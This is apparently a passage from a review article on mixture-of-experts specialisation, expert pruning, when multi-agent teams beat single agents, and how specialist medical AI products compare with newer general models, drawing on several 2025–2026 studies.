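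Forcing every token to its language's experts gave the worst predictions, worse than letting the router learn freely. The best results came from forcing only about half of the tokens, those that clearly belonged to one language, and letting the router place digits, punctuation, names and other common tokens. Medical and legal English share far more vocabulary than languages in different scripts, such as Thai and Hebrew, so the best proportion to force would probably be lower for them.

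Falke and colleagues also compared 98 ways of balancing tokens across experts. The number of documents they balanced over mattered most. If the training program balances within a single document, it has to spread a Thai article's tokens across all 32 experts, including those that might otherwise have specialised in Korean. Balancing over many documents let experts specialise while keeping all of them in use. The choice of balancing method made little difference, and the results held in a model 35 times larger.

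These differences in training may be why released models specialise to different degrees. In *DBES*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran questions from several subjects through large commercial models and compared how heavily each subject used each expert. Their isolation score is one minus the average similarity between a subject's pattern of use and those of the other subjects. A subject scores 0 if it uses the same experts in the same proportions as the others, and 1 if it shares no experts with them.

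| Subject | Qwen3-235B | GLM-4.6 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Law | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Mathematics | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Finance | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Mixed general knowledge | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

Qwen3 separates subjects more than the other two models, but even its medical score is far from 1. The scores may also overstate the role of subject, because each subject comes from its own dataset, with its own style of question and answer.

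### Specialisation inside the experts

A paper from November 2026 looks below the level of whole experts. Each expert contains hundreds of neurons, small units that respond to a token's vector and add something to the expert's output. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) scored how much each neuron contributes on a given kind of text:

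$$I = \lVert w \rVert \sqrt{\sum_t \big(p(t)\,a(t)\big)^2}$$

Here p(t) is the weight the router gives the neuron's expert on token t, a(t) is how strongly the neuron responds to that token, and w is the set of parameters that carries the response into the expert's output. A neuron scores zero on tokens that the router doesn't send to its expert.

They applied this to six models and nine groups of text covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code, and took the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each group. The sets of neurons from two separate samples of the same group overlapped by 58% to 74%, depending on the model. Sets from different groups overlapped by 15% to 24%, compared with about 6% expected by chance.

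Some of this could come from vocabulary, since medical text uses different words from code. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on only the six to eleven tokens that appear in every group. In OLMoE, the overlap between groups rose from 23.68% to 48.24%, so shared tokens lead to shared neurons. But the overlap within a group also rose, from 74% to 86%, so about three-quarters of the original gap remained. In the other five models, 82% to 91% remained. Very common tokens therefore use different neurons in medical text and in code.

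Routing alone can't explain this result. If it did, each expert's neurons would rank in the same order of importance for every subject, and the overlap between subjects in OLMoE could be as high as 40%. It was 24%, so different subjects use different neurons within the same expert. Text format also matters, since multiple-choice questions and longer written answers on the same subject shared only about 35% of their top neurons. Comparisons between subject datasets therefore need care.

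The neurons used for only one subject aren't spread evenly across experts, either. In a layer, 13% to 23% of the experts held an unusually large share of these neurons, and together they held 66% to 83% of them. The router also sent these experts more text from that subject than from others.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies counted different things. Suppose that medical text makes up 5% of the tokens a model like gpt-oss-20b processes, and that each of the 32 experts in a layer processes an eighth of all tokens. One expert processes 40% of the medical tokens, over three times its usual share. That is 2% of all tokens, so medicine is still only 16% of the expert's work. Researchers who look at where medical text goes will call it a medical expert, while those who look at everything the expert processes will find that 84% of it is something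 else. In Lasy's test, the ratio for this expert and the medical source would be 3.2, but most of the layer's other 511 ratios could still be close to one.

Lasy and colleagues make a similar point about experts that other researchers have linked to particular languages or to safety refusals. Those results show that an expert is involved in a behaviour, but not how much else it does.

The evidence best fits the view that whole experts are scattered bundles, while neurons inside them do specialise by subject. The narrow operations that Herbst and colleagues describe could be the most active items in each bundle. It is less certain how far this holds for the largest models, because most of the detailed work used models with 7 billion to 35 billion parameters. K3 has many more experts per layer, which could leave each one with fewer topics.

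### Cutting a specialist out of a finished model

If medical text relies on a minority of experts, deleting the others might still leave a usable medical model. *Domain-Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (2025) tested how easy it is to find the experts worth keeping in DeepSeek-R1. It ranked experts by their average router scores on sample problems and kept the top 128 of the 256 in each layer. Five examples were enough to identify over 90% of the experts selected with a larger sample. The selections for four mathematics competitions overlapped by more than 84%, compared with 50% for two random halves.

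Identifying the experts a subject relies on is easier than removing the rest without harming the model. He, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Less is MoE*, removed half the experts from Qwen1.5-MoE using several published ranking methods, and its scores on mathematics and code collapsed. They argue that every expert contains a few important neurons among many dispensable ones, so deleting a whole expert removes both. Switching off 12 of the model's 1.35 million expert neurons cut its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 35.9% to 0.8%, while its scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests fell only from 59.8 to 56.7.

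Without those twelve neurons, code scores also fell, from 28.6 to 10.7, and the model produced garbled or repetitive text, so the neurons aren't a store of mathematics. He and colleagues trace the failure to a disturbance in the attention mechanism that keeps long answers stable. Multiple-choice questions are much less affected because they need only a one-token answer.

Choosing more carefully which experts to delete reduces the damage. *REAP the Experts* (2025) describes a method that deletes the experts that contribute least to a layer's output, with the aim of producing models for particular fields. Zhou and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3-30B with half its experts removed by this method, and its average score over eleven tests was 60.8, compared with 78.5 for the original. It kept more of its performance on writing code and other long answers than on question answering, where it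 kept 67%, so it may be suitable for a software company but not for a hospital.

Another approach keeps every expert but removes the less important neurons inside each one. He and colleagues report that Qwen1.5-MoE keeps its abilities after losing half its expert neurons, while its memory use falls from 26.7 to 15.1 gigabytes. When Zhou and colleagues applied the same method to Qwen3-30B, choosing the neurons with mathematics problems, the average fell from 78.5 to 29.3. Their own method, which chooses neurons using text from many fields, reached 52.7, still below the 60.8 from deleting whole experts. When it removed only a quarter of the neurons, the six models kept 91% to 98% of their original performance. The result is still a general model and only somewhat smaller, whereas the hospital wanted a small medical model.

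Deleting experts also saves only memory, since each token still passes through as many of them, whereas a small standalone specialist saves computation too.

### Building in separable experts

Developers can instead train a model so that its experts separate cleanly by subject. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) did this in *EMO* by changing one rule in pretraining. EMO's router averages its scores over a document to pick a pool of experts, then chooses each token's eight experts from that pool instead of from the whole layer. Most documents stick to one subject, so documents on similar subjects come to use similar pools without anyone labelling the text. The size of the pool varies at random, which prepares the model to work with many or few experts. Training was stable only when the load on the experts was balanced over many documents, as expected from the Amazon tests.

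The researchers trained EMO and a standard MoE model, each with 14 billion total parameters and 1 billion active, on the same trillion tokens. For each subject, such as physics or history, they then kept only the most relevant experts, and they averaged the results over subjects.

| Experts kept, of 128 | Loss in EMO | Loss in the standard model |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | about 1 point | about 10 points |
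| 16 | about 3 points | about 15 points |

EMO's experts also sorted text by recognisable subjects, such as health or US politics, while the standard model's experts grouped tokens into categories such as prepositions and proper names. The full EMO model scored slightly lower than the standard model on most tests, with 57.9 against 59.7 on reading and question-answering tasks and 12.0 against 13.9 on school mathematics, but it scored slightly higher on a broad academic test. Both models are weak by current standards, and nobody has shown that the method works at the scale of K3.

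*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) goes further and gives each expert its own data. It starts with a dense model of 7 billion parameters trained on public web text. Seven simulated data owners each copied the model's feed-forward networks and trained the copy on 50 billion tokens of their own text, such as news, code or academic papers. The public feed-forward networks and the attention layers stayed fixed, so every new expert learned to work with the same public networks. Each owner also trained one row of the router matrix, and the developers joined the experts by stacking these rows. The owners never had to pool their text, and Shi and colleagues could finish with a short round of router training on public data alone.

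Unlike Apple's sixteen separate models, the joined experts share one set of attention layers, and several can process the same token. The full model has 37 billion parameters and runs four of its eight experts at a time. The table compares it with the public model and with dense specialists, each made by continuing the public model's pretraining on one owner's text.

| Test | Public model | Best single specialist | FlexOlmo |
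|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 53.1 (mathematics) | 48.5 |
| Code | 1.1 | 21.0 (code) | 17.2 |
| Writing poems | 47.8 | 67.5 (creative writing) | 62.2 |
| Writing news | 76.0 | 77.7 (news) | 80.7 |
| Scientific literature | 48.1 | 52.0 (academic papers) | 54.3 |
| Broad academic knowledge | 55.9 | 56.5 (educational text) | 60.4 |
| Average of all tests | 42.4 | 41.8 (mathematics) | 52.4 |

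The specialists did much worse outside their fields. The code specialist scored 29.5 on the broad academic test, where guessing would give about 25. FlexOlmo avoided most of these losses but scored four to five points below the best specialist in each of mathematics, code and poetry. It uses about 20 billion parameters for each token, against 7 billion for the other models in the table, so part of its lead may come from extra computation.

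Keeping the data apart can also lower performance. In a smaller experiment with four experts, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8. An MoE model trained on the pooled data scored 46.3 with the same training compute, which was enough to cover only half the data, and 51.5 with twice the compute, which covered all of it.

If each data source has its own expert, an owner can withdraw their data by having that expert removed. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and changed little on other tasks. In an ordinary MoE model, the influence of any one source is spread across the network, so there is no single part to remove.

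A hospital that contributed an expert would still share parameters shaped by its records. To measure the risk, Shi and colleagues prompted models with the openings of 10,000 documents from the mathematics data and counted how many documents the models reproduced almost word for word. The rate was 0.1% for the public model, which was not trained on the data, 1.6% for the mathematics specialist and 0.7% for FlexOlmo. They recommend that owners of sensitive data train their experts with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any single record can influence the parameters.

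## When does a team of agents beat one agent?

The experts that different owners contribute to FlexOlmo work inside one network and share its attention layers, whereas agents in a team share only the messages they write to each other. Those messages leave out detail and use up tokens, so the team's other gains have to outweigh both drawbacks.

A team of agents can outperform one agent for three reasons. It usually uses more computation, and extra reasoning improves answers on many tasks. It divides the material, so no agent has to keep all of it in context. Its members may also have different skills if they run different models. A single agent can get the first benefit from a larger token budget, without the expense of coordination. Anthropic's research system used both extra tokens and separate context windows, so its lead over a single agent doesn't show how much each contributed.

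### The objection from shared context

Yan (2025), in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, argues that dividing context among agents is a mistake for most work. Yan works at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. The essay's example is a team of agents copying Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. One sub-agent misreads its brief and builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., another builds a bird that moves wrongly, and a final agent has to combine the mismatched parts. Sending both sub-agents the full original request reduces the misreading, but the bird and the background can still clash in style because neither sub-agent sees what the other chose. Yan writes, "Actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results." The essay recommends a single agent that does everything in sequence, with a second model to compress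 the history for very long tasks.

A theorem from information theory gives the objection a general form. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that a team's members write from C. The data processing inequality, which Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply to agent teams, states that

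$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

Here I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A single agent that has C could write the messages M itself and then reason from them exactly as the team's last agent does. If the single agent uses its context perfectly and thinks for as long as the team, it can always do at least as well.

The guarantee fails when models overlook details in long inputs, as real models do. Suppose, with invented rates, that a contract review depends on one clause. A sub-agent that reads a tenth of the documents notices the clause 95% of the time and, when it does, mentions it in its summary 90% of the time. The orchestrator then learns of the clause 85.5% of the time. A single agent with all the documents in one window does better only if it notices the clause more often than that. If the documents don't fit in one window, a single agent also has to work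 from summaries, including the compressed history that Yan recommends, so the inequality no longer gives it an advantage.

Tran and Kiela compared one agent with five team designs, giving each system the same number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes while reasoning. The questions required chaining several facts together, and the models came from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families. With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent answered 39.0% of questions correctly on average, compared with 38.0% for teams that debated and 37.6% for teams that passed the problem along a chain of agents. With only 100 tokens, teams that debated beat the single agent by 37.0% to 29.0%, but Tran and Kiela discount that result because the budget was too small for useful reasoning. At every larger budget, the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best.

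When this study held the amount of thinking equal, teams lost their advantage on questions that fit easily into one context window. But equal budgets are hard to enforce. Gemini models working alone stopped thinking well before they reached the budget, while a team's several calls produced more visible reasoning from the same budget. Asking the single agent to list possible interpretations before answering made it think for longer and raised its accuracy on one of the two question sets. Earlier comparisons that matched only the requested budget may therefore have overstated the advantage of teams.

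### 260 controlled comparisons

Using tools over many steps is harder for agents than answering a question. Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with their four team arrangements on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. Every arrangement had the same tools, prompts and total number of reasoning steps, so each member of a three-agent team had about a third as many steps as a single agent.

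The table shows each team's success relative to the single agent's. On financial analysis, for example, the centralised team raised success from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent's success | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line jobs | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
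| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts on the web | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported software bugs | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

Decentralised teams did best on the web and office tasks, but by only 9.2% and 5.6%. Across all benchmarks and arrangements, the average effect of using a team was −0.3%.

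Individual runs show why the two extremes differ. To make a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe (six blocks of diorite in two rows of three), moved the blocks to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. In a centralised team, one agent looked up the recipe, another checked the inventory and a third crafted the wall. Looking up the recipe takes one step and every agent can see the inventory, so only the third agent was necessary. Each step also depends on the one before, so by Amdahl's law extra agents can't make the job any faster. The orchestrator still had to write three briefs and read three replies for a job of three actions.

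In the financial tasks, the single agent searched for news of a merger, then company filings, then further sources, and ran out of steps before it had covered them well. The team gave regulatory news, filings and the effect on operations to separate agents, and the orchestrator combined their findings. Kim and colleagues scored the two benchmarks as almost equally complex, at 0.41 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the difference seems to come from how much each step depends on earlier ones.

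The gain on financial analysis must come mainly from dividing the work and its context, together with the orchestrator's checks. Extra reasoning is unlikely to explain it because the reasoning budgets were equal, and differences in skill can't explain it because all members of a team ran the same model.

### The 45% threshold

The strongest gains came on a task where a single agent usually failed. Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 260 results to find out where teams stop helping. Its effect of adding agents depends on P, the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average:

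$$\text{effect of more agents} \propto 0.040 - 0.236\,P$$

The expected effect of adding agents is zero at P = 0.17, a single-agent success rate of about 45%. Above that rate, adding agents lowers expected performance, because a good single agent leaves few failures for a team to repair while coordination still uses up the budget. On the two coding and command-line benchmarks, the threshold correctly predicted whether adding agents would help for 15 of 16 model-benchmark pairs.

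The exact figure is much less certain. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which could put the threshold anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. Kim and colleagues describe the threshold as their most robust finding, but all the results come from six benchmarks, and when they allowed for that small number, the term containing −0.236 was no longer statistically significant. The term that stayed significant after every correction measures only whether teams do better on tasks that a single agent also does well. A single-agent score below 45% doesn't guarantee that a team will do better, since centralised teams did no better than a single agent on web research and did worse on command-line jobs.

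The full model explains about 37% of the variation in results held out from the fitting (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A simpler version with only the language model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so the detailed measures of coordination add little. The full model is more useful for choosing an arrangement. It picked the best one for 87% of held-out cases, compared with 54% for a model that used capability alone and 20% for chance. It predicted success rates poorly on a benchmark that was not used to fit it.

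The software and command-line results come from 20 tasks per combination, so each success rate could be off by about 20 percentage points. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier. Stronger models complete more of these tasks alone, which would put more tasks above any fixed threshold, although users also give stronger agents harder jobs. The study didn't include agents trained for different fields, so it can't show whether a team with a legal specialist and a medical specialist would do better.

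### Two measures of spreading errors

An agent may build on another's mistake. Kim and colleagues estimated from the records of each run that errors caused 17.2 times as much extra work in independent teams as with a single agent, and 4.4 times as much in centralised teams. But the teams' failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's.

Independent teams failed 63.0% of the time, compared with 53.4% for a single agent, a ratio of 1.18. Centralised teams failed 53.7% of the time, almost the same as one agent. The large numbers therefore don't mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Trace-level errors also didn't help predict success once the statistical model included the other measures. It is unclear what the trace-level score measures, because it was highest for independent teams, whose members never exchange messages and had no recorded coordination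 failures.

An orchestrator's checks did reduce some kinds of mistake. Single agents lost track of facts they had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, while centralised teams did so in 8.3%. But hybrid teams, where sub-agents also message each other, had coordination failures such as misread messages and clashing assignments in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% for centralised teams.

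### What coordination costs

A single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task, so the average reasoning budget of 4,800 tokens gave it about 670 tokens per turn. Coordination takes extra turns, which cut this to about 170 tokens for a centralised team and 110 for a hybrid. Messages between agents evidently used tokens beyond this budget, because centralised teams had almost the same success rate as a single agent but only about a third as many successes per thousand tokens.

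Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of turns T for a team of n agents:

$$T = 2.72\,(n+0.5)^{1.724}$$

The curve predicts 157 turns for ten agents, 22 times as many as the single agent took. With a fixed token budget, each turn would have about 30 tokens, too few for useful reasoning. This prediction is extrapolated from small teams, and it applies only if the budget stays the same. OpenAI could use 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes equations because the total budget grew with the team.

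In programming experiments by Mieczkowski and colleagues, teams also did better when they were given a fixed division of jobs than when they had to agree on one. Typical teams with assigned jobs finished 1.36 times as fast as a single agent, while typical self-organised teams worked at 0.88 times its speed. The self-organised teams also typically failed 19 software tests along the way, against 4 for teams with assigned jobs. Agents in the self-organised teams edited the same file at once, overwrote each other's finished work or started on functions before the code those functions needed existed.

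Self-organised teams typically waited 1.4 seconds for their slowest member in each round, compared with 2.6 seconds for teams with assigned work. On the most sequential jobs, even teams with assigned work used 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent and finished 1.13 times as fast. The researchers assigned the work in advance, so these figures exclude the tokens or time an orchestrator would need to divide it.

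### How many independent answers a team gives

A common use of teams is to have several agents answer the same question and then vote. This helps only if the agents make different mistakes. In 1913 the French engineer Maximilien Ringelmann reported that people working together each contribute less as their group grows, and Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, look for a similar loss among agents. They estimate the effective size of a team, meaning the number of independent agents that would give as much variety in their answers:

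$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + c\,(N-1)\,N^{-\beta}}$$

N is the actual number of agents. The constant c sets how closely their answers agree, and β determines how quickly that agreement weakens as the team grows. If β is zero, the effective size cannot exceed 1/c, however many agents join. If β is between zero and one, the effective size keeps growing, but more and more slowly. It grows in proportion to the team only if β is at least one.

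When 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, debate hard arithmetic word problems, the fitted values are c = 0.57 and β = 0.014. N^−β is then 0.953, so the denominator is 1 + 0.57 × 29 × 0.953, or about 16.8, and the effective size is 30/16.8, or 1.8. When each agent rereads only its own earlier answer instead, c is 0.34 and β is 0.252, and the effective size is 5.8.

| Condition | Effective size, 5 agents | Effective size, 30 agents |
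|---|---|---|
| Debate, multiple-choice questions | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Debate, arithmetic problems | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Rereading own answer, arithmetic problems | 2.6 | 5.8 |

Estimates from teams of two, three and five agents predicted the effective size of teams of up to 30 with an average error of 5% to 12%, depending on the model family. A developer can therefore run a small trial before paying for a large team.

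Debate reduces variety because agents adopt the majority view. Bertalanič and Fortuna model this by giving a dissenting agent a fixed probability a of switching for each peer it reads who holds the most common answer. If each agent reads k peers in each of τ rounds, the disagreement d left from an initial d₀ is

$$d = d_0\,(1-a)^{k\tau}$$

If a is 0.1, an invented value, reading four peers for two rounds and reading two peers for four rounds both leave 43% of the disagreement. In the experiments, combinations with the same product kτ usually ended with similar levels of agreement, though the levels were less similar when agents talked for only one round. Reading more peers for fewer rounds therefore doesn't preserve variety if kτ stays the same.

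More variety didn't make the teams more accurate. On the arithmetic problems, a single attempt was right about 10% of the time. Debate raised accuracy by 16.4 percentage points and rereading by 18.2, gains that were statistically equivalent. As a control, the researchers also showed agents other agents' answers to different problems, which gave nearly the same effective team size as rereading. The gain seems to come from taking another look at the problem, not from what peers say. Like Tran and Kiela's work, the study separates the effect of extra computation from the benefit of a team, but it also tests messages with their useful content removed.

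Only mixing model families raised the ceiling. It lowered c on the multiple-choice questions from 0.85 to 0.54, but the ceiling was still under two effective agents. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to isolating different skills, but the mixed models were all general ones, so the result is weak evidence about a team of specialists. It also covers only agents that answer the same question, whereas sub-agents that read different documents produce different findings by design.

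### The size of a team and its memory

When tests add agents one at a time, performance usually peaks at some team size. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested one to eight copies of a model, which spoke in turn for three rounds. Each agent read everything said so far, and the first agent wrote the final answer. A team of n agents writes 3n messages, and the agents together read earlier messages 3n(3n − 1)/2 times. Two agents do 15 readings, four do 66 and eight do 276, so doubling the team roughly quadruples the amount of reading.

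Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters got worse as the team grew. Those with 70 or 72 billion often improved up to a point and then declined. Longer conversations could have caused the decline, so Li and colleagues padded the shorter ones with neutral text to make them all the same length, but the pattern remained. On abstract algebra, Qwen2.5-72B scored 60.8% with two agents, 72.5% with four and 64.7% with eight.

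Padding separates the number of agents from the length of the text, but the evidence for an inverted U is weak. The researchers ran 17 questions per subject three times, so the fall from four agents to eight is a difference of 4 answers out of 51. A second system with a freer debate also peaked at four or five agents on algebra, then dropped from 75% to 50% with a sixth, a change so sudden that chance probably played a part. The results are clearer on competition mathematics, where a single agent reasoning step by step did far better than the team. Several agents taking turns have trouble continuing a mathematical argument.

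Experience can also be an alternative to extra agents. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?*, gave teams a memory of past tasks, procedures that had worked, and notes on which agents were good at which jobs. They then tried teams of one, three, five and seven on 16 research tasks. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with both scores out of 100:

| Agents | Task score | Communication score | Tokens per task |
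|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.1 | 49.6 | 53,549 |
| 3 | 76.9 | 48.8 | 139,948 |
| 5 | 77.3 | 58.0 | 279,563 |
| 7 | 78.2 | 53.1 | 344,323 |

Seven agents used 6.4 times as many tokens as one for a task score only 1.1 points higher. Five agents did best on Wu and colleagues' combined measure, which averages task and communication scores over the sequence of tasks. But much of that improvement comes from better communication, which matters little to a user who only wants the finished research. The task scores of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-32B also changed by about a point between one agent and seven. Qwen3-next-80B was the exception, rising from 61.0 to 75.7. Token use grew roughly in proportion to team size, presumably because agents didn't all reread the whole conversation.

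In a separate test with 100 tasks in each of three kinds of work, memory raised the combined measure by 0.3 to 5.9 points in 11 of 12 pairings of model and kind of work. In coding, agents did better with private memories than with a shared one, perhaps because a tester has little use for a programmer's notes. Every team in the size experiment had memory, so that experiment can't show whether memory allowed smaller teams to compete. Larger teams also got more tokens, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more computation from the effect of dividing the work among more agents.

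### Reading, writing and checking

Ten months after advising against teams, Yan (2026) narrowed the objection in *Multi-Agents*, reporting that Cognition now uses teams successfully when several agents contribute ideas but only one changes the code. Agents that only search and read, such as those in Anthropic's research system or the reading stage of a due-diligence review, can't make conflicting changes.

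Cognition also uses a separate agent to review finished code. This reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each proposed set of changes, about 58% of them severe. It works best when it has not seen the coding agent's context, which is the opposite of the 2025 advice to share everything. Yan suggests that a reviewer with a clean context is more likely to question a mistake in the user's instructions. The coding agent may have filled its context window with hours of work, which makes it more likely to miss details.

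This is practical evidence that dividing the context can help, but it doesn't separate that benefit from the effect of extra computation. Cognition doesn't say how many bugs the coding agent would find if it spent as many tokens rereading its own code, and the arithmetic tests by Bertalanič and Fortuna suggest that a second look alone can help a lot.

Large groups of agents that write in parallel have also had successes. Yan mentions a web browser of 200,000 lines of code, a C compiler of 100,000 lines and a project that improved a training program over more than 10,000 attempts. Yan notes that all three have "a simple, verifiable success criterion". Agents writing a compiler, for example, can test whether it translates programs correctly, so they can detect a clash without reading each other's reasoning. As with the Navier–Stokes proof, a bad attempt wastes tokens but needn't spoil the result.

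Yan argues that most real software has no such test, because its quality depends on taste and many small decisions. For larger projects, Cognition uses a manager agent that divides the work, starts other agents and combines their work. At first, the managers gave overly detailed instructions despite having little context about the code, and wrote as if the other agents could see information that only the manager had. Agents also didn't pass on discoveries that other agents needed unless Cognition's engineers had designed the system to make them do so.

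## Do specialist models keep their lead over newer general models?

A specialist model's skill stays as it was when its developer trained it, while general models keep improving. A team of agents gets better whenever its owner swaps in a newer general model.

In March 2023, the financial data company Bloomberg described BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters that it had trained from scratch on a roughly even mix of financial and general text. OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month. Later that year, researchers found that GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on most of the financial test sets they tried, although OpenAI hadn't built it for finance. Bloomberg couldn't move its financial training onto a stronger base model without starting again. Most specialist models in 2026 start from an open-weight base that their developers can replace, so they have a better chance of keeping up with general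 models.

### Medicine: two studies with opposite winners

Medicine has the most direct comparisons. In June 2026, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, published a study in *Nature Medicine* comparing two AI products for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models. The researchers used 500 questions from each of two public tests: MedQA, which imitates the US medical licensing exam, and HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* lists the scores on both.

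| System | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 |

Claude beat OpenEvidence by three questions on MedQA, but the gaps on HealthBench are wide. Both tests are public, so the answers may have been in the general models' training data, and a panel of three AI models did the grading. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that the journal's reviewers raised this problem, and the researchers responded by adding 100 questions based on real physicians' queries. Three of twelve physicians graded each answer for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, without knowing which system had written it. The general models again outperformed the two clinical products, which did about as well as the AI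 summaries in Google's search results.

OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. Its founder, Daniel Nadler, argued that the general models had the test questions and answers in their training data, while OpenEvidence had chosen not to train on them. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of the company that owns UpToDate, said that AI graders reward answers that resemble their own. Neither objection applies to the 100 real questions, which weren't public and were graded by physicians. OpenEvidence criticised that part of the study on other grounds, saying that the researchers hadn't explained how they chose the questions and that NYU was developing a competing tool after failing to get access to OpenEvidence's. Oermann stands by the results and says the team disclosed its interests as the journal requires. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who wasn't involved in the study, found the real questions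 its most convincing part, but she also told Spichak that overall ratings of this kind favour general models because they are more fluent and conversational.

Three days after the paper appeared, OpenEvidence asked another group of researchers whether they would run a new comparison, according to Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* The resulting preprint came out less than two weeks later. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. They showed 149 physicians pairs of anonymous answers to questions from their own specialty, and asked which was better on each of five dimensions. The main measure was

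$$\text{win difference} = \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{comparisons}}$$

A system that physicians preferred as often as they rejected it would score zero.

| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7% | +29.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5% | −13.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1% | +3.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1% | −19.4% |

The lead looks smaller in individual comparisons, because physicians often saw no difference. When they compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5 on accuracy, they preferred OpenEvidence 45.0% of the time, preferred GPT-5.5 14.7% of the time, and rated the two about equal the remaining 40.3%. Length also affected the ratings. Every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer of the two, and GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons. Length can't explain OpenEvidence's lead over Claude and Gemini, whose answers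 were about as long as its own.

OpenEvidence supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. None of the researchers works for the company, and they fixed their analysis in advance and did it with the systems' names hidden. Selection bias is a bigger worry, because only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians OpenEvidence emailed completed the survey, and the questions came from people who had already chosen to ask OpenEvidence. The lead was smaller among physicians without an OpenEvidence account and on HealthBench questions, but it remained in both cases.

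Newer general models don't explain why the two studies disagree, because Gemini 3.1 Pro took part in both. It finished well ahead of OpenEvidence in the first and behind it in the second. Both studies also used HealthBench, with opposite winners. AI grading doesn't seem to be the whole explanation either. When Feng and colleagues tried AI judges on their own questions, the judges mostly agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, even though GPT-5.5 graded its own answers generously. OpenEvidence may have improved between the two tests. The questions also differed. Oermann told Palmer that NYU's doctors tended to ask GPT short questions, whereas those in the preprint were far longer. A doctor choosing a tool should probably give more weight to the study whose questions resemble their own than to either overall ranking.

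A third comparison favours the clinical products on safety. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) uses questions that doctors had sent to specialists in real consultations, and rates how harmful each plausible recommendation would be. Palmer reports that in a July 2026 update, four clinical products made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for general models. Most of the errors were omissions of something essential. This is the best evidence for the specialist models because the researchers have no tie to the companies. However, the companies could choose whether to open their systems to automated testing after the researchers had shared results from 100 hand-entered questions with them, so a company that had done badly had a reason to stay out. The results don't include UpToDate's product.

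In September 2026 OpenEvidence announced that its new model, Darwin, had scored 100% on MedQA, the first perfect score (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). It is hard to count this as a recovered lead, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had already reached 97.4% and OpenEvidence had dismissed MedQA as contaminated three months earlier. In July Nadler told Palmer that he would give researchers access to his system only if they avoided multiple-choice tests.

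### What medical training adds

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of medical training. Clinical products usually look up guidelines and research papers before they answer, and any advantage they have could come entirely from that lookup. According to TechTarget, the developers of the two products in the Nature Medicine study don't disclose their base models or training methods. Comparing a medical model with the general model it was built from isolates the effect of training better.

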